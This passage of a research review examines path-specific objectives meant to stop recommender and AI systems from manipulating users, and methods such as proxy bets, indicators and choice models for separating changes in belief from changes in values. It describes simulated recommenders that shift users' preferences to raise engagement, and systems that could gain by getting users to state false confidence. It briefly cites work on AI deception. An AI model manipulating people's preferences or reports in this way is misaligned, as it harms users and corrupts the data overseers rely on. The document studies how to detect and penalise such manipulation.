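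The simplest way to analyse such data is to see which answers change after each scenario. If a scenario about suffering also changes people's guilt, guilt is downstream of beliefs about suffering. This method finds causes but doesn't show whether they are direct. Biologists who use it on genes add a step that removes arrows a longer path could explain, but Waldorp and colleagues show that this step does not generally recover the right graph. In the graph of belief, preference and viewing, the step could delete the direct arrow from belief to viewing, since belief also affects viewing through preference. The PSO would then not reward informing people.

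Waldorp and colleagues instead used *invariant causal prediction*. To find the direct causes of guilt, it tests all 1,024 possible sets of the other ten statements. A set passes if the answers to its statements predict guilt with the same weights and the same amount of unexplained variation in every condition. The method keeps only the statements that belong to every passing set. If its assumptions hold, the chance of including a false cause is at most 5%. The method allows each scenario to change several attitudes, so it partly solves the problem of fat-handed interventions.

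The resulting graph connected seven of the 11 statements. It had arrows to guilt from the belief that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, liking the taste, support for a tax on meat, and the view that animals are inferior to people. So a factual belief and a taste appear as separate causes of the same feeling, which is the kind of structure a PSO needs.

There are several reasons not to rely on this graph. It has a path from thinking that eating meat is wrong, through support for a tax, to guilt, although supporting a tax seems unlikely to make people feel guilty. General sympathy for animals, which was not among the statements, could influence many of the answers. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

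The scenarios also didn't meet one of the method's requirements. A scenario may change several attitudes, but it may change the target only through the target's causes. A scenario aimed at guilt would presumably change guilt directly, yet the researchers gave the algorithm all 12 conditions when they analysed each statement. The scenario about the environment also ended by asking people how it influenced their attitude to eating meat, which could prompt them to reconsider all their attitudes to it at once.

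The graph also contains a loop, in which guilt and seeing animals as inferior affect each other. Perhaps people who feel guilty persuade themselves that animals matter less. A designer could represent the loop by giving each attitude a separate node at each point in time, but would need data that show which attitude changed first. The designer would also have to decide whether "animals are inferior to people" is a belief or a value, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two.

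### Measuring beliefs alongside choices

An experiment designed for a PSO would measure beliefs and values separately, before and after each message. Three hypothetical designs show what these measurements could establish.

The first is an advertisement for a series of panda films. Existing viewers already know how good the series is, so an advertisement that merely informs people of its quality should affect only newcomers. Suppose it raises subscriptions by 10 percentage points among newcomers and by 4 points among existing viewers. The 4 points can't come from learning about quality. If the advertisement's other effects are equally strong in both groups, information accounts for the remaining 6 points among newcomers. But existing viewers probably already like pandas more, so an appeal to that liking might affect them more than it affects newcomers, in which case information would account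 for more than 6 points.

The second design varies the framing. Two leaflets about a proposed nature reserve give the same facts, but one opens with the pandas it would protect and the other with the logging jobs it would end. Suppose both groups of readers answer every factual question the same way, but the first group supports the reserve more. This suggests that the leaflets changed how much weight people gave to pandas and jobs, but readers may instead have inferred something that no question covered, such as that many jobs must be at risk if a leaflet begins with them. The leaflet may also have drawn their attention to one consideration for an afternoon without changing what they value. A second survey a month later would help to distinguish a passing shift of attention from a lasting change, but it would not rule out an unmeasured belief.

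The third design gives people information directly. Researchers ask participants how many pandas remain in the wild, tell a random half the correct figure, and ask all of them again before offering a choice of videos. Comparing the answers shows whether the figure changed what people believe. If their choices change too, the reason may be the new belief or the concern that the figure aroused. Asking people how much they care about pandas would help only if their new beliefs don't influence their answers.

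Researchers could use the same measurements for a chatbot that tries to persuade people. The effects of a conversation are harder to interpret than those of a leaflet, because a conversation may also affect a person's mood, their trust in the system and their wish to be agreeable. Since the chatbot adapts its arguments to each person, two participants in the same treatment group may also have read quite different arguments.

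### Combining imperfect interventions

Researchers can learn more from several fat-handed interventions together than from any one alone. In the following made-up example, they use surveys to measure belief and preference before and after two messages, and record how much panda content people watch.

| Message | Change in belief | Change in preference | Change in weekly viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
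| Leaflet with population figures | +2 | +1 | +7 minutes |
| Film of panda cubs | +1 | +3 | +11 minutes |

Both messages change belief and preference. Suppose each point of belief adds *b* minutes of viewing and each point of preference adds *p* minutes. The two rows give 2*b* + *p* = 7 and *b* + 3*p* = 11, so *b* = 2 and *p* = 3. A PSO that permits changes in belief would count 4 of the leaflet's 7 minutes. The calculation works because the messages change belief and preference in different proportions. If both changed them in the ratio 2:1, the two equations would be equivalent and could not determine *b* and *p*.

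A third message can test the result. If it raises belief and preference by one point each, viewing should rise by 5 minutes. A rise of 8 minutes would show that something was wrong. For example, the message might also have put people in a better mood.

However, no number of messages would reveal that a survey question mixes the two variables. This is an example of the surrounded-node ambiguity. Suppose that each extra point of belief raises people's answers about how much they care by half a point, even if they care no more than before. The researchers would then record preference changes of 2 for the leaflet and 3.5 for the film. Solving the equations with these figures gives *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 3, so the leaflet's credit falls from 4 minutes to 1. The third message would not expose the mistake, because its recorded preference change would be 1.5, which again predicts a rise of 5 minutes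 (0.5 × 1 + 3 × 1.5).

Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, recommend a looser version of the same strategy, comparing experimental and observational estimates to find out which assumptions make them differ. They explain that disagreements are hard to interpret because, without a strong design, researchers can't tell whether a surprising result comes from bias, a real difference between groups of people or chance. If the leaflet study used students and the film study used pensioners, *b* and *p* might differ between them, and the solution to the equations would describe neither group. Agreement would be more informative, provided the studies didn't share a source of error, such as the same survey question.

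### Averages and individuals

Eronen's 2018 paper also argues that researchers can realistically hold other causes fixed only across groups, and that group results don't justify claims about individuals. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but it doesn't show how any one person would have responded to the other treatment. This may seem unimportant for a platform with millions of users, since its designer wants an objective that works well overall and doesn't need a correct account of each user's mind.

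That reply works for a system that treats everyone alike, but not for one that personalises. Suppose a film makes half of a platform's users fonder of pandas, so that each clicks on two more panda posts a month, and makes the other half less fond of them by the same amount. As Dong notes, opposite effects in two halves of a population can cancel out. An experiment that measured only the average effect would show no change in preferences, and the designer would leave out the arrow. But a recommender that could tell the two halves apart would show the film only to the first half, gaining an average of one click per user a month. The PSO would have no path through preference to cut, so it would count the whole gain as permitted.

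The designer could fix this by analysing the two halves separately, if they knew how to divide the users. In general, the designer has to distinguish users at least as finely as the recommender does. This is feasible if the recommender uses only age and country. But if it uses each person's full viewing history, it can distinguish users so finely that almost every group contains only one user, which leaves nobody to compare that user with.

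Platforms also have trouble preventing their experimental groups from influencing each other. Many methods assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but Bailey and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails when participants can interact. Users who see the panda film may send it to friends in the comparison group. If those friends also become fonder of pandas, the difference between the groups shrinks and the experiment underestimates how much the film changes preferences. A platform could assign whole circles of friends to the same condition, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare and less chance of detecting differences between individual users.

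## Which extra data or assumptions would separate values from beliefs?

Economists and statisticians have found methods for telling whether a film changed a user's beliefs or their values. These methods need extra data, because neither bets on a football match nor an experiment that varies only what the user sees can separate the two. Each method also needs an assumption about the user that the extra data can't test, and the influence a designer wants to measure may make that assumption false.

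### Betting on a placebo

Tsakas proposes asking about a different event, called a *proxy*. Take the woman whose paralysed husband may recover, and whose insurance choices are consistent with any belief about his chances. Suppose he joins a trial of a new drug. She knows he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo, but not whether he got one. The proxy is whether he got the drug or the placebo.

Researchers offer her bets that pay only if her husband recovers. Suppose she values $100 paid if he recovers after the drug as much as $400 paid if he recovers after the placebo, and that $400 is worth four times as much to her as $100. Both bets pay only when he is well, so the value she places on a dollar when he is well cancels out. She must think that, if he recovers, he is four times as likely to have received the drug as the placebo, so her probability that he received the placebo is 0.2. Similar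 bets that pay only if he stays paralysed show that her probability in that case is 0.6.

Let *r* be her overall probability that he recovers. Her two conditional beliefs have to average out to the announced 50%:

0.2 × *r* + 0.6 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5

so *r* = 0.25. The probability that he took the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1. A placebo does nothing, so 10% is also what she would believe if there were no trial, and this is the belief Tsakas wanted to find.

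We can now infer her values too from her indifference about the insurance policy. If she gives him a 10% chance of recovery, rather than the 90% implied by assuming a dollar is worth the same to her either way, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

The cancellation works only if she has no stake in the proxy once she knows the outcome. She presumably cares about her husband's health, but once he is well, she plausibly doesn't care which pill he took. This condition would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also regard the placebo as uninformative about his recovery, accept the announced 50% chance of a placebo, and think that the drug makes some difference. Tsakas shows that choices can test only the last of these conditions, and only if the no-stake condition holds. The other conditions matter just as much. If she privately puts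 the chance of a placebo at 45%, her actual belief in recovery is about 17%, but the calculation still gives 10%.

Tsakas argues that researchers can almost always construct a proxy. For each expert, they could put a ball in an urn, green if the expert predicts recovery and red if the expert predicts paralysis, then add equal numbers of meaningless green and red balls. They draw a green ball and tell the wife its colour and what share of the green balls came from experts. The proxy is whether the drawn ball came from an expert. As described, though, the announcement reveals too much. With a single expert, any share above zero reveals that the expert predicted recovery. Learning whether the ball was the expert's then tells her nothing more about her husband, so it can't serve as the proxy the method needs. Randomising something that affects the outcome, as the drug trial does, avoids this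 problem.

### A proxy for the football match

A designer could try the same thing on the user who watched the film about a football club. Suppose the two clubs draw lots to decide who hosts the match, and the app takes bets on the venue before anyone announces it. Some of these bets pay only if the club wins and others only if it loses. Here are the convinced user, whose belief changed, and the new supporter, whose values changed:

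| | Convinced user | New supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at home / away | 90% / 60% | 70% / 30% |
| Overall chance of winning | 75% | 50% |
| Price for a $1 ticket on the club | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| Chance that the match was at home, if the club wins | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that the match was at home, if the club loses | 20% | 30% |

The two users make the same bet on the match but different bets on the venue. For the convinced user, 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.5 gives *r* = 0.75. For the new supporter, 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.5 gives *r* = 0.5. If the app also measured each user's belief before the film and found 0.5, a PSO that permits changes in belief would credit the film with 25 cents for the convinced user and nothing for the new supporter.

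This improves on bets about the result, but it requires precise answers. If the venue hardly matters, so that the convinced user gives the club a 76% chance at home and 74% away, the two conditional beliefs become 50.7% and 48%. If the user then reported 49% instead of 48%, the inferred belief would fall from 75% to 60%.

It also requires users to reason correctly about conditional probabilities. Many people confuse the chance that the match was at home, given a win, with the chance of a win, given that the match is at home. A convinced user who made this mistake would report 90% and 10%, and the designer would calculate a belief of 0.5 from those answers. The whole rise in price would then look like a change in values, although only the user's belief had changed. In the 2022 version of his paper, Tsakas suggests collecting further data on how people update and using it to correct for departures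 from Bayes' rule. A designer would have to assume that the correction still holds after the film.

The film could also give the user a stake in the proxy. A new supporter might start going to home matches. If there is a party to spend money at after a home win, a dollar might be worth twice as much to them then as after an away win. Their bets would then imply an 82% chance that a winning match was at home, instead of 70%, and the designer would calculate a belief of 38% instead of 50%. The PSO would penalise the film for making the user pessimistic. Asking the user before the film would not have revealed this problem, because they did not yet care where the club played.

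### How often does bad news arrive?

In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) gets more information from news that arrives after the film by also using how often people make each choice. On its own, such news seemed to be no help, because a convinced user and a new supporter lower their price by the same amount when the club's striker is injured.

The frequency of injury news can help because it doesn't depend on how much the user values money. Suppose news that the striker is hurt comes before 60% of the matches the club loses and 20% of those it wins. The convinced user should expect such news before 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30% of matches, and the new supporter before 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 40%. Both pay 50 cents instead of 75 when it comes. If the app watches many similar matches, it can infer a belief of 0.75 if the price falls before 30% of them, or 0.5 if it falls before 40%.

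This calculation requires knowing how reliable the news is. Lu proves that people's choices under a single source of information are then enough to identify their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities. If the reliability is unknown, choices under two sources are enough, provided one is strictly more informative than the other. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes an application to hiring. A manager who rejects minority applicants may think they are unqualified or may not want to work with them. Job tests give the manager better information about applicants, which can correct a mistaken belief but not a dislike. Introducing tests should therefore affect hiring differently in the two cases.

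Tsakas points out that the method needs many independent decisions, which rules out one-off events such as a presidential election. A platform could pool decisions from many users if it assumed that the users share the same beliefs and values.

Lu's method also assumes that people follow Bayes' rule and that signals affect "beliefs but not tastes", in the words of UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016). This assumption only has to hold for the news the designer uses for measurement, so it still allows manipulation. The film may change the user's tastes as long as the injury reports don't. Even this could fail, because someone who reads about the striker's knee every morning may well end up caring about the club. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) presents a model in which a person's choice of information changes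 their state-dependent utilities as well as their beliefs.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes users expect bad news as often as it actually comes. Suppose the film has misled a user into thinking that the club wins 75% of its matches, when it wins only half. Bad news still comes before 40% of matches, so the app infers a belief of 0.5 and attributes the higher price to a change in values. The app makes the same mistake if the club really wins 75% of its matches and the film corrects a user who had always underrated it. Bad news precedes 30% of matches both before and after the user sees the film, so the app finds no change in belief. The app would count the film as informative only if it showed the film before matches that the club was unusually likely to win.

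The same error occurs in research on discrimination. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) show in theory and in experiments that researchers who don't allow for inaccurate beliefs will mistake discrimination caused by those beliefs for a matter of taste. A PSO based on such data could therefore give no credit for correcting a user's mistake.

### Do beliefs and values drift differently?

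Bayes' rule also limits how beliefs can drift. Before any news arrives, the convinced user expects their belief to fall to 0.5 if the striker is injured, which has probability 0.3, and to rise to about 0.857 otherwise. The average, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.857, is 0.75, the same as their current belief. The belief any Bayesian expects to hold tomorrow equals the one they hold today, which is called the *martingale property*. If they expected to become more confident, they should already be more confident.

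Values don't have to follow this rule. Someone can be sure that a month of panda films will make them fonder of pandas without being any fonder of them yet. A designer might therefore treat predictable drift as a warning sign, reasoning that information shouldn't move users in a direction they could have foreseen.

But the rule concerns what the user expects, and an observer may know more. An observer who knew that the club was going to win would put the chance of an injury report at 20%, and would expect the user's belief to rise to about 0.79 on average. Likewise, an AI system that knew more than its users would move their beliefs predictably even if it told them only the truth and they updated perfectly. To use the rule as a test, researchers would need to ask users in advance what they expected to believe afterwards, or to know that the users' initial beliefs were accurate on average.

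A related test measures how much beliefs move in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the squared change in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. In the injury example, both expected values are about 0.027. Someone whose beliefs keep moving back and forth without becoming less uncertain is not updating by Bayes' rule.

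Ordinary people fail this test badly. In a nationally representative survey of the wages people expected to earn, Brown and Chan (2025) found that beliefs moved 518% as much as uncertainty fell. In their simulations, measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the gap. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that political beliefs also break the martingale property, because people sort themselves into like-minded groups and their opinions then shift predictably. So if users' opinions drift predictably after months with a recommender, their values may have changed, or they may be updating their beliefs the way people normally do.

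### Asking people what they believe

Asking users what they believe would be simpler. If a user says the club has a 50% chance before the film and a 60% chance afterwards, and will now pay 75 cents for the ticket, up from 50, the PSO credits the film with 10 cents of the increase and the designer attributes the other 15 cents to a change in values.

Economists already combine stated beliefs with choices. Tsakas describes how Delavande (2008) used women's choice of contraceptive and their stated chances of becoming pregnant with different contraceptives to estimate how much they cared about the outcome. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the stated beliefs, and Tsakas notes that the women had a stake in whether they became pregnant.

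This method treats any change in the price that the change in stated belief doesn't explain as a change in values. That includes changes with other causes, such as a good mood or a new willingness to gamble. A comparison group that didn't see the film would help to remove changes that would have happened anyway, but not the effect of a good mood that the film caused.

Each percentage point by which the user overstates their belief adds a cent to the credit that the PSO gives the system for the film. If the user had said 70% instead of 60%, the credit would have been 20 cents. Tsakas lists several reasons why people misstate beliefs even when they are paid for accuracy, including protecting their self-image and "cheerleading", where an answer expresses support for a side. A new supporter may say 75% out of loyalty while privately thinking the match is even. The stated belief then leaves nothing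 for a change in values to explain, so the film gets the full 25 cents for turning a neutral user into a fan. A system trained on this objective would also gain by getting users to *say* that they were confident, whatever they believed.

Tsakas (2021) offers a partial remedy that adds only one question. Researchers first reward the user for an accurate forecast with a chance of winning a fixed prize. They then pick an action that would make the team more likely to win, such as paying for better medical care for its players, and offer the user a choice between two coin tosses. One toss yields either both the prize and the medical care or neither, and the other yields just one of the two.

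A new supporter enjoys the prize more if the club wins, so they choose both-or-neither. The convinced user values the prize equally either way, so is indifferent. Tsakas proves that choosing both-or-neither shows the paid forecast was too high, choosing the other option shows it was too low, and indifference shows it was accurate. Researchers need to know only that the user thinks the medical care helps, not how much it helps.

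This would detect the new supporter who forecasts 75%, but it would not show whether they actually believed 50% or 70%. It also assumes that the user values the medical care only because it makes a win more likely. A devoted fan might want the players to be healthy for their own sake.

### Two imperfect measurements of a hidden preference

Statisticians have a way to use imperfect measurements without a theory of how people choose. In *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) show that when a treatment affects an outcome partly through a variable nobody can observe, two indirect measurements of that variable can be enough to calculate the nested counterfactual a PSO needs in a single-step task. They also call these measurements proxies, but "indicators" avoids confusion with Tsakas's method.

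Suppose the hidden variable is whether a user is fond of pandas, and the platform shows panda posts to a random half of its users. One indicator is a survey question about liking pandas, and the other is whether the user picks a panda sticker when offered a free one. In this made-up example, the platform observes:

| Group | Pick the panda sticker | Click on panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Saw panda posts, say they like pandas | 68% | 76% |
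| Saw panda posts, say they don't | 32% | 34% |
| Saw the default feed | 38% | not shown any |

The designer wants to know how often users would click on panda posts if their fondness had developed as it would have under the default feed. Between the first two rows, the sticker rate rises by 36 points and the click rate by 42, so the click rate rises about 1.17 points for each point of the sticker rate. The default group's sticker rate is 6 points above 32%, so the click rate the designer wants is 34% + 1.17 × 6, or 41%.

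That is correct, because the figures describe the same population as the earlier illustration of Pearl's formula, where experiments on users' tastes also gave 0.41 clicks per post. Here the designer gets that number without observing anyone's fondness or knowing how accurate either indicator was. Ghassami and colleagues call the rule that converts sticker rates into click rates a *bridge function*, and they prove that the approach works for much more general variables if a suitable bridge function exists.

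The two indicators have to meet different conditions. Any effect of the posts on the sticker choice must come from a change in how fond users are of pandas. If seeing the posts also made everyone 10 percentage points more likely to pick the panda sticker, because they now recognised it, the sticker rates in the first two rows would be 78% and 42% and the estimate would fall to 29%. The survey answer can depend directly on the posts, so the posts can also change how people describe themselves. But among users who saw the same posts and are equally fond of pandas, the survey answer must not help predict clicks or sticker choices.

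The indicators must also vary enough with the hidden variable. If fondness has more than two levels, whether a user takes a sticker is too crude an indicator because it has only two values. The methods for learning discrete hidden causes have the same requirement.

The calculation does not show that the hidden variable is a preference. If people pick the sticker and answer the survey according to how endangered they believe pandas are, the same calculation keeps that belief at its default and lets their preferences change. If both belief and preference affect the survey answer and the clicks, the condition on the survey fails, because two users who are equally fond of pandas but have different beliefs will differ in both their answers and their clicks.

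The posts may well change both belief and preference, with belief also affecting preference and clicks. Belief is then a recanting witness, and Ghassami and colleagues' assumptions, which include cross-world independence, exclude this case. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) allows the witness to be hidden if it has two suitable indicators of its own. The paper identifies the part of the effect that runs directly from the treatment to a later variable, and from there to the outcome. In the panda example, this is the effect the posts have on clicks by changing what people care about without changing what they believe.

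A designer might well prefer to block only that path. Someone who learns that pandas are endangered and cares more about them as a result has arguably not been manipulated, and a PSO of this kind would permit that change. Wu and colleagues' estimate also remains accurate in large samples if any one of several sets of fitted models is right. But their method still requires cross-world independence, and preference, the later variable, must be measured, although belief may be hidden.

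*Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) gives a method for estimating a treatment's effect on an outcome that nobody observes, without requiring any unbiased measurement of it. A platform could use this method to estimate how much its posts had changed users' preferences, as long as it chose indicators that respond to preference and not to belief.

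## What have experiments with learned preference models shown?

Researchers have tested PSOs and related methods mainly on simulated users and in small games, where they know the causal graph because they programmed it. The experiments differ in how much of the graph the learning system has to infer. Farquhar and colleagues supplied the whole graph, including users' preferences at every step. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022) hid the preferences and trained a neural network to infer them from users' choices. To do this, they had to supply a *choice model*, an assumed formula for the probability that a person with given preferences will choose each available option. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (*Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, 2025) studied how developers of language models learn what people want from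 people's choices between answers. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, 2023) applied a PSO to deception.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Every variable and arrow, the preferences themselves, and the rule by which they change | Which articles to show |
| Carroll and colleagues | A preference variable, its general form, and the choice model | Each user's preferences, and how recommendations change them |
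| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | The graph, the choice model, and (in one experiment) each rater's objective | A score for each answer |
| Sahbane and colleagues | The whole game, including the other player's strategy | One player's strategy |

### The content-recommendation simulation

Farquhar and colleagues took their simulation from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The delicate state is a table of 100 probabilities, one for each type of user clicking on each type of article. Whenever the recommender shows a type of article, users become slightly more interested in it. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. Farquhar and colleagues treat loyalty as robust state because they see nothing wrong with earning it through good service.

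The recommender is a population of small neural networks. Each network learns to predict what users will click on, and every 10 steps the program replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. A network can score well by making its users more predictable. The path-specific objective (PSO) instead scores each network by how it would have done if users' preferences had followed a baseline. The fixed-state baseline keeps users' original preferences, the policy baseline changes them as if users had been shown random articles, and the state baseline slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step.

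Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as it did without a PSO, as intended. Whether or not its objective rewards changing people's tastes, an accurate recommender still causes more drift than a random one, because it keeps showing people the same topics.

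They also tested Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the networks to different users at every step so that they can't benefit from changes they caused. This seemed to work well at first, but only because it slowed learning. The networks eventually became more accurate and caused more drift, so a short trial would have been misleading.

A real platform can't read preferences from a program. It could estimate a similar table by counting clicks, but only because "preference" here means the probability of a click. If users clicked on more panda articles because they had learned they were well researched, the table would record a change in preference, and the PSO would not reward the recommender for that change. The simulated users have no beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether a PSO could discourage changes in taste while still rewarding useful information.

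### Inferring preferences from simulated choices

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, each preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item on the opposite side. The choice model is

probability of choosing an item ∝ (its share of the feed) × exp(β × engagement)

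where a higher β makes the user's choices more consistent.

Carroll and colleagues designed their experiment so that the recommender could increase engagement by manipulating users' preferences. They set β to 1 for users whose preferences lie at 80° and to 4 for users at 270°. For an evenly mixed feed, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. Users start near 130°. With random recommendations they mostly drift towards 80°, but a recommender trained for long-term engagement moves them towards 270°.

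The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories, each 10 steps long. A transformer (a type of neural network suited to sequences) used the feeds and choices so far to estimate the probability of each possible preference at the next step. The choice model converted this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusted the network until its predictions fit users' choices. Although training never used the true preferences, the network estimated them almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change.

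The learned model can then stand in for users while a new recommender trains. Carroll and colleagues' penalised objective adds two terms to ordinary engagement. One scores the chosen items by the user's initial preferences, and the other scores them by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. Suppose a recommender moves someone's preference from 130° to 270° and they choose an item at 270°. Their engagement is 1 when scored by their current preference but −0.77 when scored by their initial one.

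| Score, using users' true preferences | Ordinary, true dynamics | Penalised, true dynamics | Ordinary, learned simulator | Penalised, learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

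Penalised training raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 when recommenders trained on users with the true dynamics, and from 3.36 to 15.52 when they trained in the learned simulator. Some increase was expected, because penalised training maximises this sum. The more impressive result is that training in the learned simulator worked almost as well as training on the true dynamics.

The learned simulator scored the most manipulative recommenders too highly. It gave the ordinary recommender trained on the true dynamics a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33, because it overestimated how well the recommendations suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the ordinary ones.

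The penalised objective is not a PSO because it still counts engagement measured by users' current preferences. The incentive to change those preferences therefore remains, although the other two terms can outweigh it. Those terms also score items that users chose with their altered preferences, which leaves a path from preferences to reward. Instead of a penalty, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a fixed budget for how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total, and a maximum for any single step. It suggests measuring the shift between probability distributions over actions or rankings. On that measure, telling people a fact that changed their choices would use up some of the budget.

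Carroll and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the preferences that the same user would have developed under the default, which a policy baseline requires. One network infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed with different recommendations. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than their others. One reason may be that the method recovers the user's initial preferences but not the rest of their initial state of mind.

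### What predicting choices can test

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β. The further these were from the true values, the worse the network predicted choices in histories it had not trained on. A platform can't observe preferences, but it can compare predicted choices with real ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could use such comparisons to improve their choice models.

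The test works because the wrong β predicts different choices. It cannot detect a mistake that leaves every predicted choice the same, as happens when a model mistakes a change in beliefs for a change in values. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between a cat post, with an expected enjoyment of 1, and a panda post. The expected enjoyment of the panda post is the chance that it is good multiplied by how much the user enjoys a good one. At first this is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the user chooses each post half the time. A month later the user chooses the panda post 73% of the time, which under a standard choice model means its expected enjoyment has risen to 2.

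| Model of what changed | Predicted panda choices | Prediction error | Predicted panda choices with values held at their default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Belief: the chance of a good post rose to 0.5 | 73% | 0.58 | 73% |
| Value: enjoyment of a good post rose to 8 | 73% | 0.58 | 50% |

The prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the user's actual choice. New data would rule out the first model but would never distinguish the second from the third, although a PSO would treat them differently.

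Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Different estimates of a user's preferences can imply the same choices, so the data may not identify the correct one. They did not find this troublesome in their experiments because they restricted the network's estimates to a mix of four bell-shaped curves around the circle. That restriction suits users whose initial preferences the researchers drew from a bell curve, but nobody knows whether it would suit real people.

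Carroll and colleagues also explain why they supplied the choice model. Standard algorithms that jointly learn how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour require the number of dimensions in that state, which nobody knows for a person's state of mind. Supplying the choice model avoids this problem, but "preference" then means whatever hidden state would explain the user's behaviour under that model. They describe their preference variable as a hidden cause of behaviour at a given moment, and concede that it doesn't capture long-term preferences well. In a model fitted to real users, it could also reflect moods, habits and beliefs.

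Their simulated users do have one kind of belief, about what the recommender will show them next. They overestimate how much they will see of whatever is most common in the current feed. If two-thirds of it is about pandas and one-third about cats, they expect eight panda posts for every cat post. They then tend to adopt preferences that the expected content would satisfy, so the recommender changes their preferences by first changing their beliefs. These beliefs affect choices only through preferences, so they do not cause the surrounded-node ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on many other beliefs, including beliefs about the world.

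### Do real people follow the choice model?

Real people's beliefs about a recommender can directly affect their choices. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people for two five-minute listening sessions and analysed data from 657 of them. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

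Participants were randomly assigned and both groups heard random songs, so neither the music nor prior differences in taste can easily explain the result. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not, which suggests that people were trying to influence their recommendations. In a later survey, nearly half said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. A model in which choices depend only on preferences and the current feed would wrongly infer a lack of interest.

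People can also change how they turn their preferences into choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then asked them to choose between pairs of routes. One choice model assumes people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Another assumes they prefer the route with better decisions, judged by how far each move falls short of the best one available. The two models can make different predictions when a route scores well at first but leaves the vehicle badly placed.

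Showing participants the numbers that either model uses made their choices fit that model better. Training them to apply the model had the same effect, while rewording the question helped less consistently. In a different game, training still shifted choices towards the points model but not towards the decisions model, perhaps because that model was more tiring to apply. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, so they attribute these changes to how people used the rules rather than what they wanted.

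Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to get better data, since designers can train people to fit the choice model that an algorithm assumes. But it also means that an interface can change people's choices without changing their preferences. A designer who assumed a fixed choice model would mistake this for a change in preferences, and a PSO would then block the wrong effect.

### Preference data for language models

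Developers of language models commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers. The usual choice model makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions under which the data identify this difference for any pair of answers:

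- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown those texts.
- No hidden factor affects both which texts raters see and which they prefer.
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The scores themselves are not identifiable, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt would not change any choice. This does not matter for a model that answers a single prompt. But in a longer conversation, an answer can affect what the user asks next, so the unknown amount could change which answer earns the most reward overall.

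Because exact texts rarely recur, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, captures everything raters care about. The data then need to cover every combination of features, rather than every text. They tested this with rewards calculated from two features, truthfulness and how well an answer follows instructions. When the features were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model was 69.3% accurate on similar data and 64.5% on data where the features were negatively correlated. When their correlation in training was 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on similar data but 57.8% on the negatively correlated data. A model can therefore predict new choices fairly well without separating the features behind them. More varied data would fix this problem, but it would not fix the confusion of beliefs with values in the panda example.

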